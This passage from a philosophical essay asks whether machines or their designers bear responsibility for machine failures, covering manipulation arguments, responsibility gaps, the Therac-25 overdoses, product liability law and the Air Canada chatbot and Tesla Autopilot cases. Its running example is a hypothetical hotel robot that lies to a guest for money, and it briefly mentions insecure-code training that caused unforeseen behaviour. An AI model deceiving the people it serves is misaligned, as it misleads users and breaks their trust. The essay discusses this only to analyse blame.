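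The account also has a problem with failures. Gudmunsen argues that designers have a strong and stable relation to what a machine does because they would adjust the design to achieve the same purpose in other circumstances. A maker of golf balls for the moon, for instance, would use a heavier material. But makers don't adjust a design to preserve its failures. The hotel robot's makers would have prevented the lie if they had foreseen it, so their relation to the lie is less stable than their relation to the robot's polite greetings. They may still be the lie's causal source, but Gudmunsen's argument supports this less well than it does for the greetings.

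### Somebody else's values

Mele takes Beth's case to show that autonomy depends partly on history. Beth and Ann now think alike, but only Ann came by her values in the ordinary way. If Mele is right, a robot might have all the capacities autonomy requires and still not be autonomous because of how it got its values.

Pereboom notes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that anyone who excuses Plum in only some of the cases must hold that those cases fail to meet some condition for responsibility. According to Gudmunsen, John Martin Fischer's condition is that the mechanism behind an act must be the agent's own. Fischer thinks Plum fails to meet it when neuroscientists manipulate him as an adult. But he holds that Plum is responsible if they programmed him from the beginning, and that Ernie is responsible too. Manipulating an adult overrides values the adult already has, whereas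 Diana overrode nothing, because Ernie did not exist before she made him.

Fischer's distinction applies well to the robot. If a thief broke into the hotel's computer and turned an honest robot into a greedy one, he would have done to it what the dean did to Beth. If the makers built it greedy, they replaced no earlier values. So someone can hold that history matters and still deny that a designed origin is an excuse. This is also a problem for Courtenage, because his manipulated person loses the ability to choose otherwise, while a new machine has no earlier ability to lose.

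Buckareff separates the button from ordinary determinism in another way. He argues that when scientists intervene directly to guarantee Plum's decision, Plum's reasons lead to his decision only through somebody else's intention, so Plum isn't acting intentionally. He compares this with Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions and chooses to produce the matching movements. Even if the movements always match the intentions, the neurophysiologist decides what the man's body does.

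This is a good reason to excuse a robot that someone is steering by remote control, like the body that Raphael moved, but it doesn't apply to the hotel robot, whose makers weren't controlling it when it lied. Buckareff confines his argument to direct manipulation, though he notes that other philosophers have used similar strategies against Mele's zygote argument.

### Accepting the result

Other compatibilists say that history is irrelevant to responsibility. Gudmunsen quotes Harry Frankfurt's view that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". Frankfurt sees no paradox in a manipulator creating a morally free agent. If only present capacities matter, the hotel robot is responsible for its lie and Ernie for his deed. The drawback is that Beth is then as responsible for her new habits as Ann is for her old ones.

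McKenna calls this a "hard-line" reply, and defends his own version in *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom’s Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008) and later work. He thinks compatibilists should usually take the hard line, because milder replies only postpone the problem. If compatibilists excuse Plum because he lacks some ability, Pereboom can add that ability to the story. Eventually someone will describe a manipulated man who meets every condition compatibilists have proposed.

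McKenna then goes through Pereboom's cases backwards. He starts with the ordinary Plum, who grew up much as other people do and can feel remorse, pride, gratitude and resentment. An open-minded reader should not assume that this Plum is responsible, or that he isn't, because that is what the two sides dispute. If no case differs from the next in any way that matters, the same uncertainty applies when the neuroscientists press the button. McKenna concludes only that it isn't clear that the manipulated Plum lacks responsibility, and he grants that the intuition about the button counts for something on the other side.

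Moore argues that the leading hard-line replies fail, and objects in particular to their emphasis on the agent's own perspective. The hard line is difficult to accept about someone whose reasoning a stranger has just altered with a button, but it is easier to accept about the hotel robot. Nobody was interfering with the robot that night, and we are assuming it could have thought about the guest, seen that lying to her was wrong, and told the truth.

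Someone who finds Pereboom more convincing can excuse the robot, but only by excusing the receptionist on the same grounds. This would not support a claim that applies only to machines.

### A creator's excuse

Religious thinkers faced the parity objection long before anyone built a computer, because they believed everyone had a maker. In the Fourth Meditation, Descartes asks how he can make mistakes if a perfect God created him. He answers that his intellect is limited, while his will can affirm or deny anything. He errs when he judges something he does not clearly understand, although he could have withheld judgement. God gave him both faculties, and each is good in itself, but he is responsible for misusing them.

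Descartes blames himself for his own mistakes because he can withhold judgment, while his badly made clock can't avoid showing an hour. Having a maker can't explain the difference, since both have one. Chrysippus likewise distinguished people from cylinders by people's ability to withhold assent.

Descartes admits that God could have left him free and still made him immune to error, for instance by giving him a clear understanding of everything he had to judge. He suggests that the universe as a whole may be more perfect because some of its parts can err. Since his maker had an alternative, human error counts as a design failure in the wide sense. Descartes can't accept this because he has already concluded that his maker is perfect, which nobody has to assume about a robotics company.

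Kirby and Danks (2024) compare developers with a creator more directly in *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, published in National Catholic Reporter. They describe how medieval theologians gave intellect and will separate roles in making a decision. On a rainy day, a man uses his intellect to judge that he should take an umbrella, and his will to pick the red one. If his intellect leaves him only one option, he could not have done otherwise and is not responsible. One might then conclude that God is responsible, although the theologians were very cautious about this.

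Kirby and Danks suggest that developers provide the "intellect" of an AI system when they choose how it learns and what responses it can make. Their example is a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. They hold the developers responsible if the developers wrote down how the taxi should behave around crosswalks. But if the crosswalk had unusual markings, or the taxi had learned something its developers did not have in mind, they hold the taxi responsible because it acted mainly from its "will". They don't fully agree with each other about what should happen next.

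The comparison is useful for showing that responsibility can be shared, but the taxi's "will" is doubtful, because doing something unexpected is not the same as choosing it. The man could have taken the blue umbrella, whereas Kirby and Danks describe systems like the taxi as essentially deterministic and say that such systems almost certainly can't shape their own values. Unfortunately, their rule also means that the fewer situations the developers plan for, the more of the taxi's accidents would be its responsibility and not theirs.

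### Capacities or origin?

The machines discussed so far lack the capacities needed for blame, and that is enough to excuse them. An alarm clock that grew on a tree and rang an hour late would be just as blameless as one from a factory, so we can excuse the factory clock without mentioning its designers.

A machine's origin matters as an excuse only if the machine has the capacities of an agent, and even then the excuse is weak. In its simple form, it excuses people too. Attempts to limit it to machines rely on the designer's intentions or strong control over what happens, and both are most likely to be missing when a machine fails.

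Origin can still matter indirectly. Suppose the hotel robot's makers built it so that it could never question its love of money, whatever anyone told it. The design would explain why the robot lacks an ability that responsibility requires, but only the missing ability would excuse it. The same would be true of the receptionist if his father had brought him up so harshly that he could not consider any other way to live. Courtenage's threshold between strong and weak designs is perhaps best understood as a question about what a design leaves the machine able to do.

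Step 3 of the argument says that a machine acts for itself only if it can set or revise its ends in a way its makers did not supply. If this means that the ability itself can't come from its makers, then Ernie would fail the test, and so would human beings if they had a creator. A better reading requires only that the machine can assess the ends its makers gave it and change them for reasons they did not settle in advance. Step 4 then says that no machine can do this. People have to check that claim by examining machines, because the fact that machines are manufactured doesn't prove it.

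A machine's failures can be traced to its design even if being designed doesn't excuse the machine and even if it has the capacities that responsibility requires. Diana's choice explains why Ernie acted as he did, whether or not he is responsible for it. Similarly, the hotel robot might deserve blame for lying to the guest, and an investigator could still trace the lie to how its makers trained it.

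## If the design is the cause, is the designer to blame?

If an investigator traces the hotel robot's lie to the conversations its makers trained it on, the hotel knows what to change but not whether the makers deserve blame. That also depends on what they could have done differently and what they could have known at the time.

### Why causing harm is not enough

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* applies the case to machines. Suppose the driver was sober, his brakes worked, and the child ran out too late for anyone to stop. He caused her death just as a drunk driver would have, but it would be unfair to blame him, because he had no reason to expect her and could not have avoided her.

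Lack of control and lack of foresight are separate excuses. A driver whose brakes fail on a hill may see the crash coming and be unable to prevent it. A driver who reverses over a bicycle that somebody has just laid behind his car controls the car but doesn't know the bicycle is there. Either excuse fails if the driver is to blame for his lack of control or foresight, as he would be if his brakes failed after he had ignored a brake warning light for a month.

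In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) says that people usually divide responsibility for machines by asking who had control. A manufacturer publishes a manual describing what the machine will do, and an operator who then uses the machine accepts responsibility for the results. Even a candle has a sort of unwritten manual. An owner who sets fire to his house with a normally burning candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects to have to handle an exploding candle.

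Sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to be blamed for its failure. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, people blame nobody and society bears the loss.

### The drunk driver

A very drunk driver who hits a child may have no more control or awareness at that moment than the technician. People blame him anyway, because he chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for judging a later event by an earlier choice that led to it.

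*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) distinguishes two ways people can be responsible for their own loss of control or knowledge. They can cause the loss, or they can go ahead despite it. A drunk driver does the first by drinking and the second by getting into the car.

Tracing still requires control and foresight, but at an earlier moment. If a friend secretly put vodka in the driver's juice and the driver didn't notice, he made no earlier choice that anyone could blame him for. The makers of a machine usually have no control over it when it fails, so we must ask what they controlled and could foresee while they were building, testing and selling it. A firm that skips its safety tests to meet a deadline is in much the same position as the drunk driver, while a firm that tests carefully and misses a problem nobody knew about is more like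 the driver with vodka in his juice.

Porter extends tracing to cases where one person, the principal, hands a task to another, the proxy. In Porter's main example, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in a self-driving car when a child runs into the road. Because of shadows from a row of trees, the car's sensors don't immediately detect the child. The car signals Jacinta to take over, but she doesn't have enough time, and the car injures the child.

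Porter thinks three parties took part in the decision to let the car drive. Jacinta handed over the driving, regulators approved the car for public roads, and engineers set the limits within which it would act. Porter holds that what the car does is as morally attributable to these people as if they had done it personally, even if none of them could have foreseen or prevented it at the time.

Merely starting something would not make a person responsible for what results. Someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. Porter argues that in delegation, the proxy also takes the principal's place, with the principal's authorisation.

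For Porter, attributing a harm to someone means that we can fairly ask her to justify her part in it. Whether she is also to blame depends on her answer. She escapes blame only if she meets three conditions:

- She was not negligent.
- The assessment of the risk took account of moral values, such as whether the people who bear the risk also get some of the benefit.
- The purpose of using the machine was good enough to justify the risk.

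A robot that clears up nuclear waste could meet the third condition. Jacinta's trip may not, because she let the car drive mainly for her own convenience and enjoyment.

Porter is right to keep attribution separate from blame, but this standard for blame seems too strict. If Jacinta had driven to the supermarket herself and hit the child despite taking every care, most people would treat her like Williams's lorry driver. Porter replies that delegation imposes a special kind of risk, because people may be unable to stop the machine that causes the harm, and a human driver might not have caused it. But if such cars injure fewer children than careful human drivers, it is hard to see why Jacinta should be more to blame for using one.

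Thousands of other people presumably make the same kind of trip without hurting anyone. Porter accepts that they are no better than Jacinta. On this view, she is to blame for more things than they are, but she isn't more blameworthy.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over some learning machines to take responsibility for what they do. Suppose an office tower's elevators learn from the building's traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The operator did not tell the elevators to leave him there. The manufacturer can say that the elevators had changed their own settings since the sale, so it could not have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for this particular behaviour.

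If the elevators are not moral agents, they can't be blamed either. *Instrumental Robots* (2020) explains that some authors find this troubling because it seems somebody ought to be responsible.

Better programming would not necessarily solve the problem. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so Matthias regards them as a feature of this kind of machine and not just as flaws in the product. He also thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

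Matthias's argument is strongest for a single event, such as one long wait on one afternoon, and weaker for the decision to sell the elevators. He says in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning, which is already a way of tracing the failure to the maker. He dismisses statistics about how well elevators perform on average because they don't guarantee that a particular elevator will work. But makers can be to blame for accepting bad odds even if they don't know when the failure will come, as with the alarm clock's lullaby.

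The elevators' makers could also have set a maximum wait of ten minutes, whatever the elevators learned. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. Its makers perhaps could not have predicted the gallop, but they could have limited the dog's speed indoors. A responsibility gap therefore remains only where reasonable limits would not have prevented the harm and nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. There are probably some cases like this, but fewer than Matthias suggests.

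Matthias also concludes that the faulty behaviour of such machines "must be attributed to the machine itself and not to its designer or operator". If this is a claim about causes, it doesn't follow from his argument about control. In the insecure-code experiments, for example, the choice of data caused behaviour that hardly anyone foresaw. It is a mistake to infer that the design wasn't the cause because the designer isn't to blame, though people more often make the reverse mistake of blaming the designer because the design was the cause.

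### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers accept that there are responsibility gaps, and others think the idea is confused. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman divides the responses into doubt that the gaps exist, acceptance without much concern, and worry.

Daniel Tigard is among those who doubt that machines create responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace a machine's harm to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting object of blame, then nobody is responsible. It is a mistake to demand that somebody should be, and people don't speak of a responsibility gap in similar cases, such as when lightning strikes a barn.

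This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every harm must have a culprit. But the robot dog differs from the lightning because a firm chose to sell it and profited from it. The child's parents may accept that nobody at the firm is to blame and still reasonably think the firm owes them something.

In *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024), Vallor and Vierkant call the conditions of control and knowledge a red herring, because cognitive science shows that people have similar trouble controlling and understanding their own behaviour. A doctor may prescribe a drug from habit and be unable to explain accurately why she chose it, yet her patients still hold her responsible. This is a reason not to demand perfect control from the makers of machines, but it doesn't show that they always have enough.

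Kiener argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He is concerned with whether someone must answer for a harm, which he separates from whether she is to blame. On his view, a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and was obliged to guard against that kind of harm. The lorry driver meets both conditions, because every driver is obliged to try to avoid accidents. He owes the child's parents an explanation and an assurance that he took care, even though he did nothing wrong. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, that would itself wrong them.

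Kiener gives an example of a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed its software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither choice would have caused the crash without the other. Kiener thinks both of them are answerable for the whole crash, since a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it.

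That a design caused harm is therefore a stronger reason to hold its makers answerable than to blame them. If they had an obligation to guard against the harm, they owe the victims an answer, even if it is only that they did everything they could. But this doesn't fill the gap that Matthias described, because a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Deciding whom to ask is also a practical problem when hundreds of people worked on a machine. Kiener suggests that those who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that victims might approach them first.

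Another proposal is that someone accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. The University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI Research Seminar* (2022) describes Champagne and Tonkens's version, in which a military commander can and must accept liability in advance for what a machine will do. The speaker rejects this version but asks whether people could take responsibility simply by communicating that they intend to, just as they give permission by consenting.

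With an arrangement like this, victims would know whom to approach, and the commander would have a reason to refuse a machine he didn't trust. But it can't make him deserve blame for something he could not have foreseen. A father who promises to pay for any windows his daughter breaks has to pay when she breaks one, but that doesn't mean he has done anything wrong.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 could not learn, and investigators eventually found the errors in its software. It was still hard to say who was to blame for its six overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, because so many people had contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that assigning blame becomes harder as systems become more complex.

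Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much more powerful electron beam at a metal target. If the powerful beam was on and the target was out of the way, the patient received a massive overdose. AECL's previous model had separate hardware locks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the best-known investigation of the Therac-25 accidents in 1993.

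In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program missed any correction made within that time. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which meant nothing useful to her, so she pressed a key to continue. The patient died five months later.

One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing parts from earlier models. He controlled the code, and a careful programmer could have foreseen that someone might correct a typing mistake quickly. But the previous model had the same error, which its hardware locks made harmless. He would have had some excuse if he expected the new model to have those locks too, though very little is known about what he thought.

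Managers had a better view of the whole machine. They allowed it to be built without the locks, and the company's 1983 safety analysis did not consider software errors. After patients were hurt in Georgia and Ontario in 1985, AECL told a hospital in Washington state that the machine could not have caused a patient's injuries, though the complaints it had already received should have made it doubt this.

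The testers mostly tried the software as part of the complete machine and did little testing of the software's separate parts. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the Tyler accident until the hospital's physicist told him he had to type quickly. A tester who entered every treatment slowly would never have seen the problem.

The question of blame also involves regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let AECL sell the Therac-25 on the grounds that it was equivalent to earlier machines. The FDA declared it defective in May 1986, after five of the six overdoses, but hospitals kept using it while AECL revised its repair plans. The last overdose, in January 1987, came from a different software error.

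The program and the missing locks caused the accidents, but the case for blame is strongest against the managers at AECL who later kept the machines in service despite the reports. They still had control, and they had far more reason to foresee another accident than the programmer had when he wrote the code. As Kiener's pie comparison suggests, their failure to act doesn't excuse the people who came before them or make the missing tests any more acceptable.

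### Three kinds of defect

A court has to decide who pays, even if nobody can settle how much blame each person deserves. American product liability law, as the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998) sets it out, recognises three kinds of defect, which overlap with the engineers' way of sorting faults by their origin:

| Kind of defect | What is wrong | Example in an alarm clock |
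|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | This copy departs from its intended design | A badly cut gear |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | A list of dates that nobody can correct |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk | A manual that doesn't mention the list |

(A late alarm by itself would rarely give anyone a claim of this kind, which normally requires an injury or damage to property.)

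A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took all possible care. If its inspectors check every gear as well as anyone could and one bad gear still gets through, the firm has to pay for any injury the gear causes, even though no inspector deserves blame. Liability for design and warnings depends on what risks were foreseeable and what precautions were reasonable, which is closer to the ordinary conditions for blame.

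Courts often judge a design by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of this test for negligence in 1947. Suppose a firm makes garden shredders and could fit each one with a guard for 50 dollars. Without the guard, each shredder has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident that costs 1,000,000 dollars. The expected cost of leaving the guard out is

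(1/10,000) × 1,000,000 = 100 dollars per shredder

If the guard would prevent the accident, it saves 100 dollars for every 50 spent, so leaving it out is a defect. Over 100,000 shredders, the firm would save 5 million dollars by leaving out the guards but could expect ten accidents costing a total of 10 million.

If the guard prevents only 40 per cent of the accidents, it saves an expected 40 dollars and costs 50, so by this test the firm can leave it out. Any accident the guard would have prevented is still caused by the decision to leave it out. The design then causes the injury without being defective, as with the greenhouse sensors, whose makers had sensibly accepted a small risk of delay.

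The calculation also leaves out who benefits and who gets hurt. Buyers save 50 dollars each, while a neighbour's child might lose a hand. Porter's second condition would require the firm to consider whether this is fair, as well as whether the total savings outweigh the total harm.

### Two laws about software and AI

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on defective products applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software is a product, apart from free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

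Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product's ability to keep learning after its sale affects its safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The makers of Matthias's galloping dog could therefore not escape liability just by showing that it had learned to gallop after they sold it. The executive would probably get nothing for his missed meeting, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a lost business deal.

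A manufacturer that still controls a product's software after the sale can also be liable for a defective update, or for failing to supply an update the product needed to stay safe. This fits the wide sense of design, which includes decisions about keeping a machine in service.

The directive keeps one defence based on foresight. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control, though member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. The defence depends on the knowledge available to the world, so a firm can't use it just because its own engineers hadn't read the research. A firm whose training on insecure code led to an injury might have had this defence in 2024, but probably not today.

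California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

AB 316 is close to a legal version of the claim that a machine's failures should be traced to its design, since it stops a firm from defending itself by blaming the machine. But the law covers users as well as developers, and it doesn't specify which of them is liable. A developer could still show that a customer had removed a safety limit, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

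### A chatbot and a car

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel, as stated on another page of its website. When Air Canada refused to refund the difference, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

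In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what appears on its website, whoever designed the chatbot. It did not examine how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada had provided no information about that. The wrong answer could have come from the chatbot's training, an old version of the policy or something else. The decision therefore does not prove that machines are not responsible for their mistakes, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

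*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a much more serious failure, and the jury had to decide between a driver and a manufacturer. According to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

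In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It valued the victims' losses at about 129 million dollars, of which Tesla's share was about 43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay 200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about 243 million.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. In September 2026, the victims' side argued that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames McGee's recklessness and denies that any defect caused the collision. In November, it was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

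McGee's recklessness and a defect could both have caused the crash, as Carol's software and Dan's tyres did in Kiener's example. If Tesla could foresee that drivers would stop watching the road, it could have designed the car to allow for that. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports a manufacturers' association's objection that holding Tesla liable would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. The objection is fair if the driver did something no one could expect, but weaker if the company encouraged him to trust the system too much, because what a company tells drivers is also part of the design in the wide sense.

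The jury's percentages add up to 100 because a court has to divide the damages. This makes responsibility look like a pie to be divided, a view Kiener rejects. If another negligent company had contributed to the crash, Tesla's share of the damages might have been smaller, even though its engineers would have made the same decisions.

### What a court's decision can show

These laws and cases show that people can trace a machine's failure to human choices well enough to decide claims, even when the machine learns or acts without supervision. Those choices can be the designer's or someone else's. The tribunal held the company that used the chatbot responsible, and the Miami jury put most of the responsibility on the driver.

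Product liability laws are much weaker evidence about who deserves blame. A legislature may make manufacturers pay because they can insure themselves and spread the cost over all their customers, or because they can prevent accidents most cheaply. The preamble to the EU directive justifies liability without fault as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology, which doesn't imply that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

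Punitive damages come closer to blame because they are meant partly to punish. Even so, much of the argument in the Tesla appeal is about incentives. Business groups warned that the verdict could discourage new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Either prediction could be correct whether or not Tesla's engineers deserve blame.

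A company can be liable for its machine's mistakes even if the machine is an agent. If a clerk at Air Canada's ticket desk had given Moffatt the same wrong advice as its chatbot did, the airline would probably have owed him the same refund.
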